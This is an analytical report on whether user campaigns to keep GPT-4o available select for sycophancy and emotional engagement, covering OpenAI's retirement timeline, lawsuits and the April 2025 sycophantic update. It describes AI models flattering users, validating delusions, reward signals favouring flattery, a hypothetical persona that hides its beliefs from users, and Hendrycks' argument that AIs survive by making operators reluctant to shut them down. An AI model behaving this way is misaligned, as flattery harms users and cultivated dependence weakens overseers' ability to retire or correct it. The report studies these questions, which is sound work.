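# Do campaigns to preserve AI models select for sycophancy and emotional engagement?

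## What would it mean for a campaign to select for a trait?

AI developers regularly withdraw old models when they release new ones, and some users object. A preservation campaign is organised public pressure by users to keep a model available, or to have its developer keep or release the files needed to run it. The best-documented campaign concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from its chatbot ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI restored the model within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

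Many critics had said GPT-4o flattered its users, and many of its defenders wrote about it with affection. This raised the worry that if users campaign hardest for models that flatter them or engage them emotionally, public pressure may preserve traits that developers are trying to train out. The worry is based on an analogy with evolution, but here the population consists of commercial products that a company can alter, so "select for" needs a careful definition.

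### Models, weights and snapshots

A language model generates text piece by piece, using a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, to compute which piece is likely to come next. Developers set the weights in two main stages. During pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well. Post-training then shapes how the model answers as an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this stage as promoting knowledgeable, helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones.

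A model's weights stay fixed after training. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a model in use does not learn from the prompts it receives; at most, the system feeds a user's earlier conversations back in as further input. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the same model years later.

Developers often replace one snapshot of a model, a fixed and dated version of its weights, with another under the same product name. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o snapshot gpt-4o-2025-04-25 for excessive fawning and went back to an earlier GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A claim that GPT-4o was sycophantic, or that users wanted it back, is therefore incomplete without a version.

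Retirement is the end of access to a model, either in a product such as ChatGPT or through the API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Access through the two can end on different dates, and the developer can keep the weights after both have ended. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company, while continuing to retire models. A campaign that wins such a promise has saved the model's weights, but not users' access to the model.

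### Why developers retire models

The main reason is cost. According to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models a company serves. Each model's weights must stay loaded on expensive chips, even if few people use the model.

A skeptical commenter on *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation*, a LessWrong post, asked how this fits with OpenAI offering about a hundred models through its API. The two are compatible, since a company can choose to pay a cost that rises linearly. But the objection does show that retirement is partly a choice about where to spend money, and users can try to influence that choice.

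Companies also want a simpler product. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that one aim of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, was to remove a confusing menu of models. Many users had stayed with the old default and so had missed a year of improvements. On this view, the old model's popularity was a reason to drop it.

Models compete for a developer's money, because keeping an old model running leaves less to spend on something else. Without that scarcity, nobody would need to campaign, and the comparison with natural selection would hardly apply.

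### Sycophancy, warmth, emotional engagement and attachment

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) similarly defines it as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is best for their long-term prospects. Harm to the user is essential to sycophancy, so a model that agrees with a user who happens to be right is not being sycophantic.

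Warmth is a friendly, caring, emotionally responsive manner. Suppose a user shares a business plan that will lose money. A sycophantic reply calls the plan brilliant, while a warm reply might acknowledge the work that went into it and kindly explain why it will lose money. A cold reply could also be sycophantic, if it approved the plan in two dry sentences. Warmth and sycophancy may well occur together in practice, but that has to be measured.

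Emotional engagement is a model's tendency to draw users into repeated, emotionally significant conversations. It differs from warmth because users may not return to a pleasant model but may return to a teasing or dramatic one that isn't especially kind.

Attachment is the bond a user feels with a particular model, such as friendship, trust or love. *Please Keep GPT-4o as a Long-Term Option and Allow Default Model Selection*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, praised GPT-4o's "tone, warmth, and conversational stability" and also called it a sister. The praise describes the model, while "sister" describes the user's relationship to it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) collected 150 social media posts from the days of the switch to GPT-5 and found users describing GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend, which is also evidence of attachment.

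Posts expressing love for a model are good evidence that users bonded with it, but much weaker evidence of what the model did to earn the bond, such as whether it flattered them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treats attachment and sycophancy separately. It reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 is less sycophantic, then observes that users with no AI-related delusions can still form powerful bonds with these models.

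### The claim as its proponents put it

The general argument predates the GPT-4o campaign. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, imagined two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so involved in daily operations that switching it off would be painful. People would eventually deactivate the first, and the second would remain. An AI can therefore improve its odds of survival by making its operators reluctant to shut it down, for instance by making them rely on it for their wellbeing. He also imagined some AIs taking on human traits that appeal to compassion, and governments responding by granting them a right not to be deactivated. This was a prediction about future autonomous agents, and he offered no data on chatbots.

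Two years later, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described something closer to the mechanism in practice. Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found people promoting an AI "persona", a character that the model plays in conversation. Most cases began with GPT-4o. These users shared prompts designed to bring out similar personas, stored descriptions from which a persona could be recreated elsewhere, campaigned for AI rights, and posted manifestos, many of them explicitly intended for the training data of later models. Her evidence is one person's reading of public posts, so it can't show how common the pattern is among GPT-4o users, most of whom never posted about a persona.

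The theory predicts that gap in the evidence. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas*, an earlier essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical persona named Stella who believes she is conscious, denies it to the user, and asks the user to delete the conversation and never mention it. Stella might exist now, and hardly anyone would know. People mostly hear about personas that provoke users into discussing them, and that discussion then shapes both what users expect and what later models train on.

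The claim is that some models behave in ways that lead users to bond with them. These users defend their model when the company tries to retire it, and the company gives way more often than it otherwise would. Defended models therefore last longer, and later models come to resemble them. Nobody has to intend this. Hendrycks says that selection can favour self-serving behaviour without any self-serving motive, and gives the example of a parasitic fluke that steers ants up blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them. Even if Heylighen is right that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, the claim could still hold, because users supply the drive to preserve them.

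However, evolutionary reasoning cannot settle which traits win without evidence about actual models. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's findings, predicts different outcomes for different routes of spread. A persona that depends on a long relationship with one user does badly if that user breaks down, so this route should favour personas that do their users little harm. Personas that spread by getting text into training data face no such limit. On this reasoning, campaigns by long-term users might even favour models that are good for people.

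### Four conditions

Hendrycks takes his test for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. It requires that individuals vary, that later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and that some variants propagate more than others. For preservation campaigns, the third condition covers two separate facts, so the test has four conditions.

1. **Models differ in the trait.** If every available model were equally sycophantic, saving one over another would change nothing.
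2. **Defence goes with the trait.** Users must defend the more sycophantic models more, or more effectively, than the less sycophantic ones.
3. **Defence raises the chance of being kept.** A loud campaign that the company ignores selects nothing.
4. **The trait reaches later models.** Otherwise the effect ends when the defended model finally goes.

Differences between models can seem obvious but not show up when measured. *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, five times each, and scored 2,100 responses. Empathy, the quality that users said they missed, did not change between the models, but the balance between caution and engagement did. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, so the result doesn't show how the full GPT-5 compared, but it is a good reason to measure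 a trait before explaining why it survived.

Showing that people defend models with a trait more than models without it requires evidence from a whole population of models. One sycophantic model with passionate defenders is a single observation, and it has to be compared with the sycophantic models that nobody missed and the blunt ones that people fought for.

It is hard to show that a campaign saved a model, because developers sometimes keep popular models for their own reasons. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to paying subscribers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains the choice partly by the model being "beloved by many users" and partly by its interest to researchers. Users' affection evidently influenced the decision, but the announcement doesn't show that public pressure did.

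Later models can inherit a trait from a defended model in several ways. A developer might deliberately give a successor the manner that users asked for. Text written by or about the old model might enter the new one's training data. Someone might also copy the model. Fortune (2026) reported on users trying to preserve GPT-4o themselves by training a model on its responses. None of these routes requires an exact copy, because selection only requires that later versions resemble earlier ones to some degree, as Hendrycks notes.

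### The arithmetic

Evolutionary biologists have a standard way to write this down, and it applies to any population whose members vary and persist at different rates. Let z be a model's score on some trait and w the chance that its developer keeps it. The selection differential S is

S = cov(w, z) / mean(w)

where cov(w, z) is the covariance, a measure of how far w and z rise and fall together. S equals the average trait score weighted by each model's chance of being kept, minus the plain average. A positive S means that the trait is more common among the models likely to stay than among all the models that were there to begin with.

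The response R is the change in the average from one generation of models to the next:

R = h × S

The share inherited, h, ranges from 0 if nothing carries over to 1 if successors fully match the kept models. Breeders of plants and animals use the same rule to predict how far a herd or crop will improve. The rule is a special case of the Price equation, the general formula for change in a trait, which Hendrycks cites in support of his three conditions.

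An invented example shows how the numbers behave. Four models score 8, 6, 4 and 2 for sycophancy, so the plain average is 5.

| Model | Sycophancy (z) | w, no campaign | w, campaign for A | w, campaigns for A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **S** | | **0** | **1** | **0** |

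With no campaign, every model has the same chance, so the weighted average is also 5 and S is 0. A campaign for model A triples its chance, which raises the weighted average to (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.5 = 6, so S is 1. If successors inherit half of the difference, h is 0.5 and R is 0.5, and the next generation averages 5.5. If other users then campaign just as successfully for model D, the least sycophantic of the four, the weighted average falls back to 5 and S returns to 0, even though both campaigns succeeded.

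One successful campaign is weak evidence of selection because S depends on all the models, including those that users defended for different qualities and those that disappeared without complaint.

Chance matters too when the population is this small. If the developer picks one of the four models to keep by lottery, then half the time the model it keeps will be more sycophantic than average, even though there was no selection for sycophancy.

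S also doesn't measure motive. Suppose A's defenders love it because it writes good fiction, and would have campaigned just as hard for a blunt model that wrote equally well. S for sycophancy is still 1, but the campaign has selected a sycophantic model without selecting for sycophancy. Developers could satisfy these users with a model that writes equally good fiction but doesn't flatter them. That model wouldn't satisfy users who defended A because it flattered them.

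### Other pressures towards the same traits

A flattering model can appear and spread without any campaign. Heylighen argues that people select technologies for how well they satisfy their users, so AI is selected to be submissive, or sycophantic. He distinguishes market selection, which eliminates products people don't want, from training, which adjusts a model directly in response to feedback.

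Training on user ratings changes the behavior of a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's responses and the developer turns their judgments into a reward signal, a score used to make some kinds of response more likely. Hendrycks points out that raters can only reward what they think is right, so the process also rewards false statements that fit their mistaken beliefs. Any resulting sycophancy is present before the model has users to defend it.

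Commercial reliance on usage selects for traits through competition between products. A company that earns money from frequent use has reason to invest in whatever brings people back, and its competitors have reason to imitate it, as Hendrycks says rivals did with TikTok's addictive short clips. This pressure reflects the behavior of everyone who uses the product, whereas a campaign reflects only the views of those who speak up, who may be few and may want something different from the rest. Usage figures also mislead, since, as Willison observed of GPT-4o, many people stay with the default.

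All three can push in the same direction, which makes a campaign's effect hard to isolate. If model A in the invented example already had a 0.75 chance of being kept because it brought in more subscribers, S would be 1 before anyone campaigned, and a campaign that left the chance at 0.75 would have added nothing. The effect of a campaign is the difference between what happened and what the company would have done without it, and outsiders can rarely observe what the company would have done.

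### Developers can remove a trait

Unlike natural selection, developers can decide which traits should persist and act on that decision. *Persona Parasitology* lists this as one way its own analogy might fail: "We control the training process". A company can keep a popular model running for its fans and train the next one to flatter less.

Let d be the number of points of sycophancy that the developer removes from every successor, so that the change between generations is h × S − d. In the invented example, with the campaign for A alone, h × S is 0.5. If the developer removes 2 points, the change is −1.5 and the average falls from 5 to 3.5 in the next generation, even though the campaign succeeded and the trait was partly inherited. A campaign might also lower d, even if it fails to save the old model, by making a company nervous about releasing a successor that users will find cold.

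Hendrycks doubts that developers will keep this kind of control. He argues that competition undermines good intentions, because even if some companies build well-behaved systems, others will build less scrupulous ones and outcompete them. In the case of sycophancy, a company that trains out flattery would lose users to one that doesn't. The strength of this objection depends on whether users do leave, and whether they leave because the flattery is gone or because something else was lost with it.

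## Did the campaign for GPT-4o keep the model available?

A campaign can select for a trait only if it changes which models stay in use. GPT-4o is a good test, because OpenAI withdrew the model, brought it back when users protested, and withdrew it again while they were still protesting.

### Launch, removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model could take in and produce text, images and speech. At the demonstration, presenters interrupted it mid-sentence and it laughed at jokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted one word that day, "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. ITHome's Chinese news report *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026; roughly, "Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going") follows the story from this launch to October 2026.

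The Wall Street Journal, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, reported that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. The company therefore had a commercial reason to keep the model.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit, many users complained that the new model seemed stupider and asked for the old one back. Altman soon agreed to let subscribers to the paid Plus plan keep using GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models. GPT-4o returned within days. ITHome calls this the only victory of the movement known to its supporters as Keep4o.

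OpenAI later said it reversed its decision because some subscribers had told it that they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI had already removed the model when it heard this, so the August 2025 reversal is unusually good evidence that public pressure changed a company's decision.

### Restricted access, August 2025 to February 2026

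Users regained only part of their access to GPT-4o. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for each new chat.

In late September 2025, some subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes replied when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publicly that this was a safety measure. Supporters petitioned OpenAI to stop substituting another model, but the company continued to do so. The campaign had kept GPT-4o available, but not in some of the conversations where users were most likely to bond with it, so it did not fully preserve the behaviour that many of the model's defenders valued.

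Altman took questions again in a livestream in late October, and questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. He said that some users loved the model and that it was harming some users. He promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now, and said he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models that people liked more.

Three weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of shutdowns. This was the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, as opposed to the dated snapshots that businesses build software on. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* included one critic's view that the campaign was a symptom of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its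 retirement.

The existence of a campaign can't establish that sycophancy or emotional engagement drove it, since people also protest when they lose a product that works well for them. In November 2026 subscribers complained in much the same way about the coming retirement of GPT-5.6, which they praised for its intelligence and writing, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

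### The retirement notice

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It would also remove GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, on the same day.

OpenAI (2026) explained GPT-4o's retirement separately. It said it had used feedback from GPT-4o users in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it considered those improvements to be in place. It also said that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models allowed it to concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI gave no safety reason in the announcement.

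Supporters posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions and flooded the comments on Altman's livestreams. Many thought it cruel to withdraw the model the day before Valentine's Day, because some users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with it. Supporters also returned to a Change.org petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, which started in April 2025, before the model was first removed. ITHome reported that the petition passed 20,000 signatures after the January notice and stood at 23,930 in October 2026. To Vima also gives a figure of more than 20,000 for February, but across more than half a dozen petitions, so the size of the largest one at the time is uncertain.

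Despite the signatures, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February, as scheduled. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They brought several hundred paper cranes and put up users' messages about how the model had helped them in daily life.

### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI published only a percentage, so any estimate of the number of people depends on the total number of users assumed. Altman had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. The low estimate of 100,000 corresponds to a total of 100 million, which ChatGPT had reached by late 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported "hundreds of thousands".

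OpenAI counted the people who chose GPT-4o on a given day, so its figure is best compared with everyone who used ChatGPT that day, rather than with either total. Daily users are fewer than weekly users but far more than 100 million, so the answer would fall between the two estimates. A daily count also misses some regular users, since someone who talked to GPT-4o twice a week would be counted on only two days out of seven.

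The published share of 0.1% doesn't measure how many people preferred GPT-4o, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and couldn't choose it. If, for illustration, one user in twenty had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o for every new chat, so anyone who forgot, or didn't care enough to open the submenu, counted as a user of the newer model. A petition of 2 February 2026 made a related complaint, that ChatGPT had for months been switching users to GPT-5 automatically and leaving them to switch back by hand.

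These objections matter less for people strongly attached to GPT-4o, who would presumably open a submenu to reach it. The figure is therefore fair evidence that few subscribers felt strongly enough to seek the model out every day, though it is poor evidence of how many mildly preferred it. It is also the relevant figure for running costs.

However, Altman had said in August that usage would determine how long the older models lasted, and OpenAI then made GPT-4o available only to paying users, in a submenu. Those restrictions lower usage, whether or not the company intends that, so a low count is weak evidence of how many people would have used GPT-4o as the default.

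### The harms that OpenAI had to consider

People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. OpenAI hasn't published this explanation, and it rests on unnamed sources, but it fits Altman's remark in October that the model was harming some users and the company's earlier decision to divert sensitive conversations to another model.

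By then OpenAI faced a growing number of lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its denial, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026), OpenAI attributed any harm to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. In November 2025 plaintiffs filed seven more suits together, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

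Early in February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen M. Murphy, agreed to coordinate the Californian cases, so that one court handles them together before trial. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, and To Vima 13. The case list in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes the Raines' suit. The court found that the cases raise common questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs. The judge did not decide whether GPT-4o had harmed anyone, and he paused the cases until a trial judge could take them on.

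More claims followed the retirement. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent, which the states have yet to prove.

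Also in October, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death on 12 February, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. They allege that the model drew up a plan for her to come off her medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the allegations as unproven and contested. An OpenAI spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued. Retiring a model allows a company to respond this way, though it can't undo past harm.

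The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbot-related delusions, has compiled about 300 cases and says that most involve GPT-4o. Reports to a support group can't show how often such delusions occur. They also don't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. For more than a year, it was the model most ChatGPT users talked to, so most cases would probably involve it even if every model carried the same risk.

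Other users credit GPT-4o with saving their lives. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He said it had since helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents, and that thousands of people could say the same. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona had made her more confident. She feared that removing GPT-4o could lead some users to suicide.

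This testimony has the same weakness as the allegations, because nobody knows what Estrella, or the people who died, would have done after talking to another model or to a person. Both kinds of account can be true, since a model that encourages whoever is talking to it may steady one person and confirm another's delusion. Without knowing how many users GPT-4o helped and how many it harmed, nobody can say whether withdrawing it saved lives.

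OpenAI would have had reason to retire GPT-4o even if the model had helped more people than it hurt. A death that a family blames on a chatbot can lead to a lawsuit and years of bad publicity, while someone whose life a chatbot saved will at most post their thanks and sign a petition.

### Asking for the weights

After the retirement notice of 29 January, while GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT, some supporters also petitioned OpenAI on 2 February to release the model's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. By October the petition had 472 signatures, about a fiftieth as many as the one to keep the model in ChatGPT. Weights are of little use without the hardware and skill to run them, which may explain part of the gap.

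In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. The choice of version is significant. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI went back to a March version after withdrawing its excessively flattering update of April 2025, and that the model remained sycophantic. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a November 2024 snapshot instead.)

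The coalition argued that releasing the weights would be safe because OpenAI, in its August 2024 safety report, had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. But OpenAI had also rated it a medium risk for persuasion, the category closest to what the plaintiffs allege, and the report predated the March 2025 version by more than half a year. The coalition asked OpenAI to promise at least not to delete the weights if it would not release them yet. Anthropic had made that promise about its own models in November 2025.

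The latest proposal came on 7 October 2026 from a supporter who posts as BlueBeba. He asked OpenAI to adopt an archiving policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data, training methods or internal tools. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. The release would answer the usual objection about cost, because OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model. He also accused the company of inconsistency for treating GPT-4o as too outdated to offer and too valuable to give away.

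Those two positions are compatible, because a model can be too costly to serve and still reveal to competitors how its developer builds models, even without the training recipe. The greater difficulty is that releasing the weights can't be reversed. OpenAI could divert sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o in September 2025 and withdraw it in February 2026 only because the model ran on its own servers. Anyone with the weights could run GPT-4o without those safeguards indefinitely, which is a strong reason for a company defending lawsuits over the model to refuse. ITHome reported in October that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' requests.

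### The last versions in the API

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use it through the API, and anyone willing to pay could use it through software that called the API. OpenAI has been ending this access in stages. On 23 October 2026, after six months' notice, it shut down gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the version from the original launch. The two remaining text snapshots, from August and November 2024, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's list as of November 2026.

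OpenAI announced the January date on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason for the short notice. The announcement came on the day the eight states filed their suits, but it also covered GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI named one replacement for all of them. A general retirement of older models therefore explains the timing at least as well as the suits do.

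Developers protested little this time. In mid-November, a thread about the missing notice, posted in the OpenAI Developer Community's *Deprecations* section, had 200 views and no replies. The users most attached to GPT-4o had talked to it in ChatGPT, where they had lost access to it in February.

### How much the campaign achieved

The campaign won paying users about six months of access to GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed the model on 7 August 2025 and very probably wouldn't have restored it without the protests. The effect was limited, since free users gained nothing and subscribers didn't always reach the model they had selected. In 2026, supporters were better organised and had more signatures, but they didn't win a similar extension. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which had no campaign of that size.

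The API offers a further comparison, because OpenAI serves many models there and publishes their dates. The release and shutdown dates collected by endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* give these lifetimes, in whole months:

| Model | Release | Shutdown | Months in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | October 2026 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |
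| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |

Models released later have had shorter lifetimes, and GPT-4o's lifetime is what we would expect from its release date. Neither its supporters nor its critics seem to have changed that lifetime much. But OpenAI shuts models down in batches, so the table could hide an effect of a few months.

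### Whether reports of harm shortened the model's life

If sycophancy leads to lawsuits and lawsuits lead developers to retire models, legal pressure could select against sycophancy even while campaigns select for it. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, thinks the suits worked, though he has an interest in saying so. The internal reason reported by the Wall Street Journal also supports his view.

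This explanation fits the dates less well. In November 2026, TechRadar quoted OpenAI's general practice of retiring models "two generations back" from a new release to free computing power. The company seems to have been doing this since the start of the year. It removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT two months after releasing GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates the removal of GPT-5.1 to 11 March 2026, eight days after the release of GPT-5.3 Chat. GPT-5 lasted about six months in ChatGPT and GPT-5.1 about four, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Under this practice, OpenAI would have retired GPT-4o by February 2026 even if nobody had sued. OpenAI also left the dated snapshots in the API for most of another year, which would be odd if it had thought the model too dangerous for anyone to use.

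The reports of harm may have mattered more because they kept OpenAI from making an exception for GPT-4o. Anthropic made one when it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, partly because users loved it. OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4o, which also had devoted users and had helped ChatGPT grow, but it was facing a dozen lawsuits over that model. Two models from two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic had already committed to preserving its models. Still, if OpenAI would have made an exception for an equally popular model without GPT-4o's record, then GPT-4o lost its place in ChatGPT because of the reports of harm, and selection in this case worked against the trait that critics feared the campaign would preserve.

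## How sycophantic was GPT-4o?

Much of GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy comes from an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Users fought to keep a different version in August 2025 and February 2026, so the April update's flattery doesn't establish how sycophantic that version was.

### How the April 2025 update went wrong

In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. Each involved new post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI first trains a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then scores the model's own responses and uses reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

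Each score combines reward signals for whether the answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. A response can therefore score high overall while doing badly on one signal.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

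An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one:

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the primary signal has all the weight, the honest reply scores 0.8 and the flattering reply scores 0.5. If OpenAI gives the thumbs signal a quarter of the weight, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.7 to 0.65, and training makes the model flatter more, even though the primary signal is still higher for the honest reply. With these numbers, the flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than about 43% of the weight.

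The example also shows why testing each change separately can fail. Two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight towards users' approval would look harmless alone but would tip the balance together. OpenAI described a similar pattern in its changes to user feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations) and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI called this an early assessment and hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs signal contributed.

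Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that when a model is trained on several rewards, training will always increase the one that is simplest to increase. Pleasing the user is often simpler than being right. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. The thumbs buttons work this way. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it's good, which a stranger rating the same reply lacks.

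### Why OpenAI's tests passed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The April update generally did well on them. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

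OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users liked the update. But an A/B test that relies on users' approval has the same weakness as the thumbs signal, because a model that has learned to please users will do well on both, whether or not it helps them.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were likelier to return every day. By then the return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley's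 team.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. In this report's terms, the team was objecting to emotional engagement as well as sycophancy.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI knew that some of its expert testers had doubts, but released the model because users in the A/B tests liked it.

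Lambert rejects a theory popular among AI insiders, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He says the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about user retention at all. The Times's reporting suggests this is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI used return rates to help choose between candidate versions, and HH did well on that measure. Even if OpenAI didn't set out to build a flattering model, choosing between versions this way can favour sycophancy before any user has campaigned to preserve a model.

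### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. People share the most striking replies, so screenshots don't show how often this happened. But OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

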